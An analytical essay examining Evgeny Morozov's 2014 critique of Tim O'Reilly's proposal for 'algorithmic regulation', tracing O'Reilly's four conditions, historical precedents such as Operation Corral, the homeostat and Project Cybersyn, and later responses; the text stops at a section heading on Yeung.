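# Evgeny Morozov's "The rise of data and the death of politics" and the argument over algorithmic regulation

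## What is algorithmic regulation, and what did Tim O'Reilly propose?

Algorithmic regulation is a method of governing in which an authority states the result it wants, measures whether it is getting that result, and automatically adjusts its rules in response. Tim O'Reilly, an American technology publisher, introduced the phrase in 2011 and later developed it into a proposal for reforming government. The term does not refer to laws that regulate algorithms.

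Evgeny Morozov attacked the proposal in "The rise of data and the death of politics", an essay that the Guardian and its Sunday sister paper, the Observer, published on 20 July 2014. It also ran under the headline "Why the internet of things could destroy the welfare state". The internet of things is the mass of everyday objects, from cars to fridges, that carry sensors and send out data. The American site Truthdig reprinted passages under the second headline, without the "Why".

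O'Reilly founded O'Reilly Media, which publishes computer books and runs technology conferences. He helped popularise the terms "open source" and "Web 2.0", and from 2009 he argued that government should think like the provider of a platform that others build on. Morozov grew up in a mining town in Belarus and in his early twenties trained journalists and bloggers across Eastern Europe to use new media. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Evgeny vs. the internet* (2014), he grew frustrated with that work, partly because he saw governments use the same tools for surveillance. In his second book, *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he attacks "solutionism", his word for treating political and social problems as technical ones to fix with apps, sensors and feedback.

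### From mortgage relief to a book chapter

Tim McCormick, who reproduced the post on his website, believes the phrase "algorithmic regulation" originated in something O'Reilly wrote on Google+, a now-defunct social network, on 19 September 2011. O'Reilly complained that President Obama had authorised $7.6 billion to help homeowners escape foreclosure, but 18 months later the money had reached only about 7,500 of them. Banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes in the same period. O'Reilly thought the government should have set a target for the number of mortgages relieved, or set the conditions that justify changing a loan, and left the banks to meet it. Officials would then have tested outcomes instead of managing a process. His model was Google, which tests the quality of its search results and removes the bogus ones, rather than having a bureaucracy approve websites before they appear.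 He conceded that the analogy "isn't exact".

The sum and the dates match the Hardest Hit Fund, which the US Treasury announced in February 2010, so O'Reilly's diagnosis can be checked against an official audit. SIGTARP, the special inspector general for the government's financial rescue programme, audited the fund in *Factors Affecting Implementation of the Hardest Hit Fund Program* (2012). It found that by the end of 2011 the fund had spent $217.4 million, about 3 per cent of the money, on 30,640 homeowners. The Treasury had set no measurable goals, and SIGTARP recommended that it adopt some, including a minimum number of homeowners to help, which is close to what O'Reilly had asked for.

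His other suggestion, leaving matters to the banks, looks weaker. Large mortgage servicers, the companies that collect homeowners' payments, stayed out of the programme for nine months. They cited the administrative burden and the lack of guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies. A Florida official told the auditors that the money was a carrot for servicers but there was "no stick". A numerical target would probably have exposed the failure sooner, but it would not have made the servicers take part, and O'Reilly does not say in his post who would compel them.

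The Living Library's notice *Reinvent Regulation* advertised an online roundtable on 23 April 2013 about applying O'Reilly's idea of algorithmic regulation to the financial industry, with guests from Google Search and the Treasury. Morozov had already listed "algorithmic regulation" among O'Reilly's "new memes" in *The Meme Hustler* (2013), a long polemic in the magazine The Baffler. He complained that O'Reilly's catchwords recast political reform as a matter of efficiency and innovation.

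O'Reilly published his full proposal in 2013 as *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, chapter 22 of Code for America's book *Beyond Transparency*. He sat on the board of Code for America, which helps governments apply lessons from the technology industry. Open data means data that anyone may inspect and reuse.

### The four conditions

O'Reilly starts with machines, companies and doctors, and turns to government only afterwards. A car's electronics regulate the mix of fuel and air in the engine. Credit card companies watch for fraudulent charges, doctors adjust the dose of an anaesthetic, and mail systems keep out spam. He finds four features in all of them:

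1. a deep understanding of the desired outcome;
2. real-time measurement of whether the system is achieving it;
3. algorithms, by which he means simply sets of rules, that make adjustments as new data come in;
4. a deeper review, at intervals, of whether the algorithms are correct and work as expected.

A spam filter shows how these fit together. The desired outcome is that genuine mail reaches the inbox and junk doesn't. The filter measures its results by counting the messages that users mark as junk and the ones they move out of the junk folder. When many users mark messages from one sender as junk, the filter gives that sender a worse score and sends the sender's next message straight to the junk folder. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's measured results change what it does next.

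The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 messages are junk, and that a filter catches 90 of them but wrongly hides 9 genuine messages. A stricter setting catches 97 but hides 45 genuine messages. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how much worse it is to lose a real letter than to delete an advertisement by hand. Data about the messages can't settle that, so somebody has to decide it before the loop can start.

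The fourth condition covers failures in which the algorithm works as designed but no longer serves its purpose. If people press the junk button to get rid of newsletters they once signed up for, the filter will respond as its designers intended and get steadily worse at its job. Only a review that checks the filter against its original purpose will catch the error. As O'Reilly describes it, Google's search engine has a safeguard of this sort. Its software demotes a result when users click on it and come straight back to try another link. Google also gives searches to tens of thousands of people, asks whether they found what they were looking for, and changes the algorithms if too many say no.

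McCormick raised the difficulty about outcomes with O'Reilly on Twitter in February 2014 by asking about "wicked problems". The term comes from a 1973 essay by the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, and it describes policy problems where people's values conflict, so they cannot agree on what a solution would be. O'Reilly replied that being unable to solve every problem is no reason to ignore techniques that work better for others. McCormick then asked what the defined goal would be for housing policy in San Francisco, and his record of the exchange contains no answer. O'Reilly's reply is reasonable for a method of limited scope, but he claimed more for it in a later interview with Daniel Araya, *Tim O'Reilly talks algorithmic regulation, cyber-terrorism*, where he said that "all government regulation should work as learning systems".

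### Laws that last, rules that change

O'Reilly argues that laws should set "goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits" in terms broad enough to last. Regulations, which spell out how officials carry out the laws, should be more like code, which programmers revise whenever it fails to do what they wanted. For instance, a legislature might require roads to be safe and leave the speed limit on a given road to a regulation that changes with the weather.

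O'Reilly objects to rules that outlive their purpose. He contrasts the recent US healthcare bill, at nearly 2,000 pages, with the 1956 act behind the interstate highways, which ran to 29. He also repeats a story from Gordon Bruce, a former chief information officer of Honolulu, whom officials there told that a change he wanted was against the law. When Bruce pressed them, it turned out that the rule was a regulation, and then that it was a policy one man had put in place twenty years before.

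O'Reilly supports regulation. He rejects the view that government should leave markets alone, and he wants regulators to act faster and more systematically against misconduct by banks. US agencies already write detailed regulations under broader statutes, so his proposal is new in how quickly rules would be revised and in letting measurements trigger the revisions. Much therefore depends on what is measured, because a statute that requires "fairness", one of the outcomes O'Reilly would write into law, does not specify how to measure it.

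### The chapter's examples

Central banks are O'Reilly's best example from government. They adjust the money supply to influence interest rates, inflation and the wider economy, and they publish the data they rely on. Most people accept their role even when they dislike a particular decision, which he attributes to the banks having clear goals, measuring results publicly and correcting course visibly. But central banks are an odd model for automation, because a committee of people weighs the figures and makes the adjustment.

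The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, is O'Reilly's example of a regulator that has partly adopted this approach. After the frauds of Bernie Madoff and Allen Stanford, the SEC began to use models that flag hedge funds whose returns are well above those of rivals with the same stated strategy. Investigation and negotiation then proceed slowly, one case at a time. Google, by contrast, changes its rules quickly when it detects a new kind of spam, and O'Reilly wants the consequences of financial misconduct to be just as systematic. The comparison overlooks that the SEC's slow process gives a fund the chance to contest the accusation, as it is entitled to do, whereas a website that loses its place in search results is subject to a private company's judgement. O'Reilly's point about disclosure is better. If firms must publish timely, complete data that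 computers can read, investors and other companies can also look for signs of misconduct.

O'Reilly makes his strongest claims about taxis. The ride-hailing services Uber and Hailo asked passengers to rate drivers and removed those who gave poor service. This is a reputation system, which collects ratings of people or firms and uses them to reward or exclude. O'Reilly judged that it did a better job for customers than "any amount of government regulation". He wrote that reputation had replaced regulation entirely, "seemingly with no ill effect", at services such as Lyft and Sidecar, which let people without a taxi licence carry passengers. He cites only users' experience for these judgements, and no data. He says taxi rules exist to protect quality and safety and to keep the right number of cars on the road. Passengers can rate courtesy and punctuality, but they cannot check for safety problems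 such as worn brakes. A restaurant project he also praises avoids this weakness by placing health inspectors' findings next to customers' opinions on the review site Yelp.

O'Reilly uses speed limits as an example of regulation with sensors. He foresees systems that use satellite positioning to ticket drivers automatically whenever they break the limit, and he grants that most people would find this "intrusive and alarming". He then asks the reader to imagine a limit that changes with traffic and weather, so that drivers may go faster when the road allows it. He points out that the aim was always to make roads safe rather than to slow cars down. He expects similar systems to set road tolls by actual traffic, vary the price of parking, and replace fuel taxes with a charge per mile.

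Much of what O'Reilly recommends for the present is more modest. He once asked how many people used a government job-search site for veterans that cost $5 million a year, and was told "a couple of hundred", or about $25,000 per user. Nobody had a routine for calculating such a figure. O'Reilly considers this calculation a simple form of algorithmic regulation if officials make it whenever a contract comes up for renewal. He adds that once an agency knows its interventions work, it should begin to automate them.

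### Safeguards

O'Reilly accepts that his proposal would give regulators more power and that they could abuse it. He first addresses mission creep, in which an agency collects data for one purpose and later uses it for another. In his example from 2013, other agencies were asking the National Security Agency for data it had gathered to fight terrorism abroad, to use in domestic cases that included copyright infringement. He would still collect the data but strictly limit any use beyond the original purpose. He also wants governments to check results against the original goal as well as compliance with the rules, and to keep the underlying data open to audit and, where possible, to the public.

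O'Reilly is more specific about privacy. He acknowledges that a system that tracks speed also tracks location, but says it need not store the location of anyone who stays within the limit, or can anonymise the data for use in traffic control. This limits what the state keeps, but the system must still read every driver's position to identify who is speeding. The rule is also harder to apply to the mileage charge, which requires at least a running total for every law-abiding driver. Beyond this, O'Reilly calls for "a strenuous discussion" of the trade-off between data collection and its benefits.

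O'Reilly recognizes that openness could help people cheat, but he only partly solves this problem. Google and the card companies keep their methods secret so that cheats cannot game them, and a regulator would have the same reason for secrecy. He answers that Google's users can judge the results for themselves and switch to Bing. Taxpayers who distrust the tax authority's algorithm cannot switch to another authority, so they depend entirely on audits and legal limits for protection.

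### Morozov's first reply

Morozov responded to the idea at length in MIT Technology Review's *The Real Privacy Problem* (2013), nine months before the Guardian essay. He used O'Reilly's phrase more broadly, to describe a style of administration in which officials use a constant supply of personal data to solve public problems without having to justify themselves to citizens. His main example was nudging, which means changing the setting of a choice to steer people towards one option without forcing them. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and former White House official, had championed it. Morozov imagined a phone that alerts its owner before an unhealthy or unwise act but never explains what is wrong with the act.

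Morozov drew the argument from Spiros Simitis, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who had warned in a 1985 lecture that automated data processing would fit people to a standard model of the good patient, taxpayer or employee. Morozov called the result "invisible barbed wire" because people feel free and do not notice that others have limited their choices. He argued that stronger individual rights over data would not remove it if people kept giving the data to the same institutions. He also argued that the decision to share data affects other people, because once enough healthy people send their fitness records to an insurer, those who refuse look as if they have something to hide, and pay more. He therefore proposed that people consider refusing to track themselves, as a political act, and that designers build services to provoke thought, such as an app that estimates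 how many people would lose health insurance if insurers knew everything.

In his *Beyond Transparency* chapter, O'Reilly writes about fines, prices, ratings and the removal of bad actors, but does not mention nudging. Morozov combined two programmes, one for revising rules and one for steering individuals, on the grounds that both rely on continuous data about what people do. O'Reilly told Araya that he regretted the name "algorithmic regulation" because it made "an easy target" for people hostile to technology.

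## What does Morozov argue, and does the argument hold?

Morozov argues that algorithmic regulation is an old idea from cybernetics and that the means of politics cannot be separated from its ends. He says a government that manages effects instead of causes needs ever more control. He also argues that sensors record what individuals do but miss the injustices they suffer, so the burden of improvement falls on individuals. Finally, he claims that ratings and tracking replace the collective protection of the welfare state. His claim about means and ends holds up best against O'Reilly's chapter, and his claim that algorithmic regulation relieves institutions of responsibility holds up worst.

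### A New York bridge in 1965

Morozov opens his Guardian essay, *The rise of data and the death of politics* (2014), with the arrest of Gloria Placente, a 34-year-old housewife from Queens, on 24 August 1965. She was driving to the beach when a dozen patrolmen surrounded her car at the Willis Avenue bridge, in front of 125 reporters. She had driven through a red light fifteen months earlier and ignored the summons. The New York police were launching Operation Corral, short for Computer Oriented Retrieval of Auto Larcenists. Officers at one end of the bridge radioed the number plates of oncoming cars to a teletypist, who fed them to a Univac 490 computer, which compared them with a list of 110,000 cars that were stolen or belonged to known offenders. If it found a match, the teletypist alerted a second patrol car at the far end. The check took about seven seconds.

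Press reports from the time support this. TIME's *Traffic* also mentions 125 newsmen and a dozen patrolmen, and adds four busloads of senior police. Margaret Jones, in *Fighting Crime With Science* (1966), quotes the driver as saying "It should happen to your mother!" and puts the crowd at 200.

Corral wasn't algorithmic regulation in O'Reilly's sense, because it had no feedback loop. The computer looked up plates on a list, and nothing it found changed the rules. But the police used it in a way that came close to the mission creep O'Reilly worries about. They had named the system after car thieves, yet at its launch they used it to arrest a woman over an unanswered traffic summons.

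Morozov finds the larger lesson in *The automated state* (1967), a book by Robert MacBride, a little-known advertising executive. Americans were then debating a national data centre that would pool government statistics, and MacBride thought his contemporaries had missed what a state could learn by combining records. Nobody checks whether a person bowls on Sunday or goes to the library, but a computer can find patterns in that person's purchases, debts and earnings. In MacBride's example, a man's choice of magazines indicates how likely he is to look after his property. MacBride expected citizens to keep their political rights, but thought these would come to resemble "those of a small stockholder in a giant enterprise".

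MacBride was describing predictions about individuals, whereas O'Reilly's loop checks whether a rule works. That can often be done with totals alone. For example, a road authority can count the crashes at a junction without knowing who was driving. MacBride's warning therefore applies to O'Reilly only where the loop needs records of named people, as it does for automatic speeding tickets, per-mile charges and driver ratings.

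### The homeostat

Cybernetics is the study, begun in the 1940s, of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and societies. Morozov had already covered this history in an April 2014 talk, *Big Data; Small Politics*, and he complains that O'Reilly presents a principle as new when the founders of cybernetics would have recognised it. The complaint is only half fair, because although O'Reilly writes of a "revolution", he doesn't treat his opening examples as new.

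Morozov's historical example is the homeostat, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in 1948 from four Royal Air Force bomb control units. Each unit had a pivoted magnet, and when any magnet moved, a current pushed the other three. The wiring stayed the same while the magnets were near the centre. When one swung out by about 45 degrees, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until a setting brought the magnet back. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations.

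Ashby called this property ultrastability. An ultrastable system can reorganise itself and stay stable under disturbances its designer did not foresee. In Ashby's example, a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, and it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would also worsen the roll at first, but once the roll became large it would try other connections until one levelled the plane.

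Ashby's homeostat tried random settings and kept the first one that worked, though Morozov credits it with "cleverly redeploying its spare resources". A government can't test rules that way, because the failed trials would harm people. O'Reilly's scheme leaves the deeper reorganisation to the periodic review, so it resembles the homeostat less than Morozov suggests.

The homeostat does support Morozov's argument in another way. Ashby decided before he switched it on that stability meant keeping its magnets near the centre. The machine could search through hundreds of thousands of settings for one that kept them there, but it could not assess whether the centre was the right place for them.

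The origins of algorithmic regulation prove little about its politics. Morozov acknowledged this in a New Yorker article that October, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*. He wrote that O'Reilly's idea rests on the same principle as the socialist planning of the British cybernetician Stafford Beer.

### Ends and means

O'Reilly's first condition is "a deep understanding of the desired outcome". Morozov objects that this separates the ends of politics from the means. Everybody wants education, health and security, he writes, but they disagree about how to provide them. People used to argue openly about whether the market or the state should provide them. Once they see the choice as one between slow laws and quick feedback, they overlook that disagreement.

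This argument is the fullest form of his charge of solutionism. In an extract from his 2013 book, published in Policy Options, Morozov says he took the word from architecture and urban planning, where it meant a taste for impressive answers to complex and disputed problems. He adds that some of the things solutionists try to fix, such as inefficiency and ambiguity in politics, may not be problems.

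The objection applies even to speed limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a transport ministry raises the limit on some of its roads, and its sensors show that drivers save 400,000 hours a year and four more people die. If an hour is worth £20, the time saved is worth £8 million, or £2 million for each extra death. The higher limit is then justified only if the ministry values a life at less than £2 million, and sensors can't determine that value. The value of an hour is also a judgement, and at £30 the threshold rises to £3 million. The calculation also leaves out whether the people who die are the ones who save the time. O'Reilly says the aim of a speed limit is "to make our roads safe", but a limit must also take travel time into account, since safety alone would justify limiting cars to walking pace.

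The example also applies to the choice of means. If the ministry keeps the lower limit, it could enforce it with satellite tracking in every car, with police patrols, or by narrowing the roads so that drivers slow down. If all three led to the same number of deaths and the same journey times, a loop that measured only those two things would rate them equally, even though only satellite tracking requires the state to read the position of every car.

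O'Reilly partly answers this. His chapter in Beyond Transparency leaves goals, rights and limits to law, so a legislature could set the value of a life or forbid tracking. He doesn't claim that feedback makes politics unnecessary, though Morozov implies he does. But he also wants those laws to be broad, and a law that requires only "safety" leaves the £2 million question to whoever writes the regulation.

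O'Reilly's exchange with Tim McCormick about "wicked problems" shows the same gap. O'Reilly answered that a technique need not solve every problem to be worth using. That is a good defence of spam filters and fraud checks, where nearly everyone wants the same result. But McCormick pointed out that O'Reilly seemed to need prior agreement on the outcome, which wicked problems lack. O'Reilly therefore narrows the method's range without saying who decides which problems fall inside it. Even setting a speed limit, which looks like a technical matter, requires someone to put a value on a life.

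Another participant, tweeting as "stop the cyborgs", complained that O'Reilly's position implied that only outcomes matter, not due process. O'Reilly dismissed this, saying it had nothing to do with anything he had written. In his chapter he does say the law should specify rights, so the complaint is overstated. Still, it came closer than anything else in the exchange to Morozov's point about means. In a 2017 rewrite of the chapter, available on O'Reilly Media's website, O'Reilly did acknowledge that "both sides can debate the correct objectives".

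O'Reilly's proposal to leave mortgage relief to the banks supports Morozov's argument better than anything in his essay. O'Reilly presented it as a change of method, but it would also have moved decisions about struggling borrowers from public officials to their lenders. This is the choice between state and market that Morozov says the language of efficiency hides.

Morozov is careless about Singapore. He says O'Reilly "praises" the country for embracing algorithmic regulation. After describing variable speed limits and automatic tickets, O'Reilly writes in the chapter that such a future "might be seen by many as an assault on privacy", that early versions exist in countries like Singapore, and that they will probably spread. This is a forecast with a warning rather than praise, though O'Reilly does sound untroubled by it.

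### Causes and effects

The essay takes its most ambitious step from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who lectured in Athens in November 2013. In *For a theory of destituent power*, Agamben (2014) says that governments before the eighteenth century tried to prevent famines by storing grain in public granaries and banning its export, both of which hurt production. The French economist François Quesnay proposed letting famines happen and managing them once they came, by freeing trade at home and abroad. Agamben sees this as the basic rule of modern government, which governs effects because causes are difficult and expensive to govern. He argues that such a government must multiply its controls, because effects can only be checked and controlled, while governing causes would require understanding them. Morozov describes algorithmic regulation as this programme "in technological form".

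Agamben was talking about security. His modern examples are fingerprints, iris scans and video cameras, and he doesn't mention feedback systems. His famine example also doesn't show that governing effects takes more control than governing causes. A ban on grain exports is itself a control that officials have to enforce against merchants, and Quesnay's policy removed it.

O'Reilly's proposal also fits the idea of governing effects only in part. He wants regulators to look at outcomes instead of processes, which sounds like governing effects. But in one of his examples, data mining in New York City linked illegal apartment conversions to a higher risk of fire and led building and fire inspectors to work together. The data there pointed towards a cause. Morozov's own examples are mixed too. A phone that blocks texting at the wheel acts on a cause of crashes, though not on whatever makes people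 feel they must answer messages while driving. How deep a government looks for causes seems to depend more on its political will than on its technology.

This step in Morozov's argument is most convincing on terrorism. He argues that the intelligence services turned a subject connected with history and foreign policy into a problem of spotting threats through constant surveillance. An agency that measures itself by the threats it detects has a strong reason to collect more data but little reason to ask what causes the threats.

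Morozov also raises the problem of speed, using Google's system for estimating flu from searches. The system overstated the number of infections, possibly because heavy media coverage led healthy people to search, and others could show this only afterwards. His essay leaves out O'Reilly's section on risks, where O'Reilly calls for limits on reusing data and for auditable records. This is a serious omission in a critique of O'Reilly's chapter. But an audit also comes afterwards, so it can correct the rule for the next person only after the first has been fined or visited by the police.

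### What sensors miss

Morozov also considers who ends up under observation. Italy's *redditometro*, or income meter, compared people's recorded spending with the income they declared. Morozov accepts that such tools could make existing laws work better, but objects that they are useless against very rich families who move money offshore or get exemptions written into the law. He wants O'Reilly's review of whether systems work to include the question "for whom are they working?" The question is a good one, but older methods of enforcement can't collect a tax that the law doesn't impose either.

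Morozov's examples from health policy are stronger. In 2013 Westminster council and the Local Government Information Unit, a think tank, proposed linking housing and council benefits to claimants' gym visits, recorded on smartcards. In May 2014 another think tank, 2020health, suggested tax rebates for people who stopped smoking, kept their weight down or controlled their blood sugar. Morozov thinks such reports reflect an unstated belief that unhealthy people deserve punishment. He is inferring that motive, since 2020health mentioned only rewards, but the effect may not differ much from punishment, because if the government has to raise the same revenue, rebates for people who qualify mean higher taxes for everyone else.

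He then argues that food companies' power and class differences also make people ill, and that a wearable sensor can't detect either. "The devil doesn't wear data," he writes. This holds for wristbands but not for data in general. Death registers and income surveys have long shown that poorer people die younger, and the argument that class affects health depends on them. What a government learns depends on what it measures, and the schemes he cites all monitor the claimant or the patient.

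Morozov badly misdescribes O'Reilly's chapter when he says algorithmic regulation shifts attention from "institutional and corporate malfeasance" to the guidance of individuals. O'Reilly also wanted to apply it to big banks, writing that "systemic malfeasance needs systemic regulation". Morozov mentions neither this nor O'Reilly's demand that financial firms disclose their data. He could have replied that drivers and claimants are easier to monitor than banks, which have lawyers and lobbyists, so a method meant for both would in practice fall mostly on drivers and claimants. Morozov hints at this argument in his passage on tax but never makes it in full.

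### Ratings in place of welfare

Morozov ends his argument by predicting that ratings will follow people from one service to another until a good record becomes "a highly personalised social net" for the honest and hardworking. He quotes Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, who looked forward to a world where everybody has a reputation and can become an entrepreneur. Morozov sees the same outlook in the fashion for "resilience", which in his view teaches people to prepare individually for dangers they no longer expect to remove collectively. The welfare state, he says, was instead meant to relieve certain anxieties so that people could get on with their lives, and judging it by efficiency misses that purpose.

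O'Reilly's proposal was narrower. In his chapter, he recommends ratings for taxis, lodgings and restaurants, and doesn't mention pensions, sick pay or unemployment benefit. Morozov's argument is stronger when he addresses O'Reilly's advice that governments adopt such systems "where there are no demonstrable ill effects". Somebody has to decide what counts as an ill effect, and having a stranger score every encounter may be one, even if the service improves.

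The threat to shared protection comes more plausibly from insurance, which O'Reilly told a conference would be the "native business model" of the internet of things. Suppose 100 households each have a 1 in 100 chance of a £10,000 fire each year. Leaving aside the insurer's costs, each pays £100 a year. If sensors then show that ten households carry all the risk, at 1 in 10 each, the insurer can charge those ten £1,000 and the others nothing. It takes in the same £10,000, but the households no longer share the risk. The higher price may make the ten more careful if they are careless with candles, but if they are tenants in buildings with bad wiring, they pay for their landlords' neglect. Morozov doesn't work this through, but insurance pricing gives his prediction a mechanism that ratings alone do not.

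### Morozov's alternative

Morozov rejects both technophobia and a simple defence of the old welfare state. He agrees with left-wing critics that the welfare state's bureaucracy disciplined the people it helped. He also thinks that listing the exact protections it offered was a design flaw, because the system could not easily deal with forms of exploitation that nobody had foreseen. He therefore wants welfare that is decentralised and "ultrastable", and makes three proposals.

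A guaranteed basic income would replace some welfare services with cash. The state would not need to know why someone needs money, or whether they went to the gym. But a fixed payment isn't ultrastable in Ashby's sense, since it doesn't reorganise itself when conditions change. If rents doubled, someone would have to measure the loss and raise the payment. The same payment would also cover less of what a person needs if they require a wheelchair or a carer. Morozov gives no amount, and does not say which services would go or who would pay. Earlier in the essay he writes that financial markets would never approve the spending needed to modernise the welfare state, and he doesn't explain why they would approve a basic income.

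He also wants people to be able to form political communities around causes they choose themselves, rather than causes set in advance by parties and trade unions. This follows from his view that disagreement is a normal part of politics, and it would give people somewhere to argue about the £2 million. The proposal leaves open how such groups would win anything as large as a basic income, which would take a parliamentary majority and therefore, in most countries, a party.

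His most concrete proposal is for communications networks that are free to use, hard to track and open to "new, subversive uses". He blames the left for having no technology policy of its own, and suggests that the infrastructure should belong to the people. The demand for public ownership is blunter in the title of his 2015 interview with the New Left Review, *Socialize the Data Centres*. The networks he proposes would help citizens organise without being watched, but they would do less about the records a state collects by right, such as tax returns, benefit claims and number plates like the one that got Gloria Placente stopped at the bridge.

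The essay hardly mentions the harm that refusing algorithmic regulation could do. In *Our privacy problem is a democracy problem in disguise* (2013), Morozov had asked people to accept at times "more risk, imperfection, improvisation, and inefficiency" for the sake of democracy. If a tracking system would save four lives a year, refusing it also does harm, and his own argument requires that citizens know that figure before they decide.

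## How have later writers used, answered and extended the argument?

Morozov's essay drew replies within days, but the scholars who later developed the idea of algorithmic regulation mostly worked from O'Reilly's chapter or gave his phrase a new meaning. A historian of technology pointed out that a socialist government had used a similar feedback method forty years earlier, which makes it hard to argue that such methods belong to one side of politics. Computer scientists took up the question Morozov had emphasized most, who decides what the system is for, but did not cite him.

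### Early responses

The blog post *Thoughts on algorithmic regulation*, published just after the essay, raises the possibility that O'Reilly and Morozov are "coming at the same thing from different angles". One example is San Francisco, where parking meter prices change with use. The blogger concedes that people may exploit such systems for profit, citing the app MonkeyParking, but adds that public pressure was already countering this. This conciliatory reading works better for parking than for welfare. A wrong meter price costs a driver little and the city can soon correct it, but Morozov complains that quick correction in welfare hides a disagreement about who should provide it.

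A 2014 MetaFilter forum thread, *the how of politics is as important as the what of politics*, presented the essay alongside O'Reilly's chapter and two papers on nudging, connecting algorithmic regulation and nudging as Morozov had. John Danaher's January 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also discusses Morozov's fear that data mining will nudge people's decisions, but it predates the essay and responds to his earlier writing.

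In August 2014 Lambert Strether attacked O'Reilly's chapter in *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson*, a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism that doesn't mention Morozov. Strether points out that O'Reilly asks for open data but not open code. Strether also describes how contractors emptied the Tjosaas family's house because a bank's computer system had given them the wrong address, and asks how people fined automatically by software could appeal without being able to read the program.

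The Tjosaas case exposes a gap in O'Reilly's fourth condition, the periodic review, although it involved no feedback loop and contractors with a paper list could also have gone to the wrong house. Suppose a system issues a million speeding tickets a year and one in a thousand is wrong. Reviewers could reasonably judge the system a success, yet 1,000 people would be fined for something they didn't do. Because a review corrects only the rule, those people would need a way to appeal, which O'Reilly's four conditions don't include. Strether adds that fines give an authority a reason to leave such errors uncorrected.

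Strether also doubts the data. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, had just reported that 33 companies had used diesel fuel to frack at least 351 wells without a permit, and that companies had altered their records afterwards. But the group found this out from FracFocus, an industry-backed database. Although disclosure didn't stop companies from altering their records, it let outsiders catch the changes, as O'Reilly had said open data would.

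The longest example in the post concerns the boundaries of a problem. Google had programmed its self-driving cars to exceed the speed limit by up to 10 miles per hour when the traffic around them did. In St Louis County, which contained 91 municipalities, some small towns raised half their general revenue from traffic tickets. Software that slowed cars near speed traps would therefore cut the budgets of poor towns such as Ferguson, where police had recently shot a resident and riots had followed. A question about safe driving becomes a question about local taxes and segregation. Strether says O'Reilly "evaded answering" a question about such wicked problems. That is a little harsh, since O'Reilly did answer McCormick's first question, though apparently not the one about housing.

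### Project Cybersyn

Eden Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, cites Morozov's essay once, in a list of works on cybernetics, and otherwise argues against O'Reilly. Medina, a historian of technology, wrote a 2011 book on Project Cybersyn, a computer network that Stafford Beer and a team of Chilean and British engineers built for Salvador Allende's government. Allende won Chile's presidency in 1970 on a promise of democratic socialism. By the end of 1971 the state controlled more than 150 enterprises, including 12 of the country's 20 largest companies, and had little experience running them.

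Each factory sent 10 to 12 figures a day to a central computer by telex, a system for sending typed messages over a wire. The figures included raw materials, energy and worker attendance, which served as a measure of worker satisfaction. Researchers had set a normal range for each figure. The software looked for values outside the range, tried to forecast trouble, and alerted managers and officials. The government could intervene only if the factory failed to solve the problem within a set time.

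Medina matches Cybersyn to O'Reilly's list of conditions. The desired outcome was higher production, daily telexes supplied the measurements, and the software detected changes that called for an adjustment. Nobody had much chance to test the fourth condition, because the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project. The match on the third condition is looser than Medina suggests, since Cybersyn's software raised alarms but people decided what to change. O'Reilly's own example of central banks is a loose match for the same reason.

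Even so, Cybersyn suggests that regulation by feedback doesn't inherently favour one kind of politics. O'Reilly admired Uber for doing better than government regulation, while Allende's engineers used feedback to run nationalised industry. Morozov drew the same parallel between O'Reilly and Beer in "The Planning Machine", his October 2014 New Yorker article, so he is unlikely to have thought that feedback was inherently a free-market device.

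Cybersyn does support a narrower claim about means, that whoever sets the normal ranges decides what counts as an emergency, whatever the government's ideology. Beer wanted workers to help set the ranges, but Medina found that almost no one except engineers and researchers did. The network's main practical success wasn't neutral either, because it helped the government withstand a strike. When a national strike grew to include 40,000 truck drivers in 1972, the government used the telex machines to find open roads, distribute supplies and keep factories running. This was fast communication rather than feedback control.

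Medina draws five lessons from the project. The state can direct technology towards ends that the market would not serve, as when Beer proposed that workers should model their own factories and control the system. Old equipment can also have new uses, as in Cybersyn, which used several hundred telex machines and one of Chile's roughly 50 computers. Medina also argues that privacy protects freedom, that people should be able to understand and control the algorithms that govern them, and that governments should redesign their institutions instead of treating technology as a fix.

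The lesson on privacy is the most useful for O'Reilly's proposal. Chile's limited equipment forced engineers to decide which figures the government needed, and a dozen a day revealed little of what went on inside a factory. Medina wants designers to choose that restraint now. One model is openPDS, an MIT system from 2014 in which an app sends a question to a person's own data store instead of collecting all the data. The same approach could improve O'Reilly's automatic speeding tickets. A car could compare its own speed with the limit and report only violations, so the state would never receive the position of a driver who obeyed.

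The lesson on understanding algorithms has less support. Medina argues that workers who helped build the models would have seen how the system judged their factories, but concedes that this is theoretical. Coding the workers' knowledge into software might also have weakened their position in the long run, because managers could then have used that knowledge without them.

O'Reilly wants regulation to behave more like code, but Medina ends by asking how to make algorithms "function more like law". This would involve attention to how institutions develop and adopt algorithms, and bodies that protect civil rights. The proposal is only a sketch, but law already offers what Strether found missing, such as a text people can read and a right of appeal. Law is also slower, and O'Reilly valued speed highly. A legislature could keep some of the speed and some of the legal protection by fixing the bounds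 of a speed limit, say 50 to 70 miles per hour, and letting the limit move between them.

Morozov's later work moved from the method towards the question of who owns the machines. When he called for public ownership of data centres in 2015, his interviewers at the New Left Review described him as having moved from criticising Silicon Valley's talk to debating the internet's relation to neoliberalism, the politics of free markets and privatisation. He also remained concerned with the future of welfare, the subject that closes the Guardian essay. The subtitle of his 2018 Spanish book, *Capitalismo Big Tech*, is a question about whether the result will be welfare or "digital neofeudalism". His attention to ownership is sensible if feedback can serve either a socialist ministry or Uber, since ownership may be what distinguishes the two uses.

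### Yeung's wider definition

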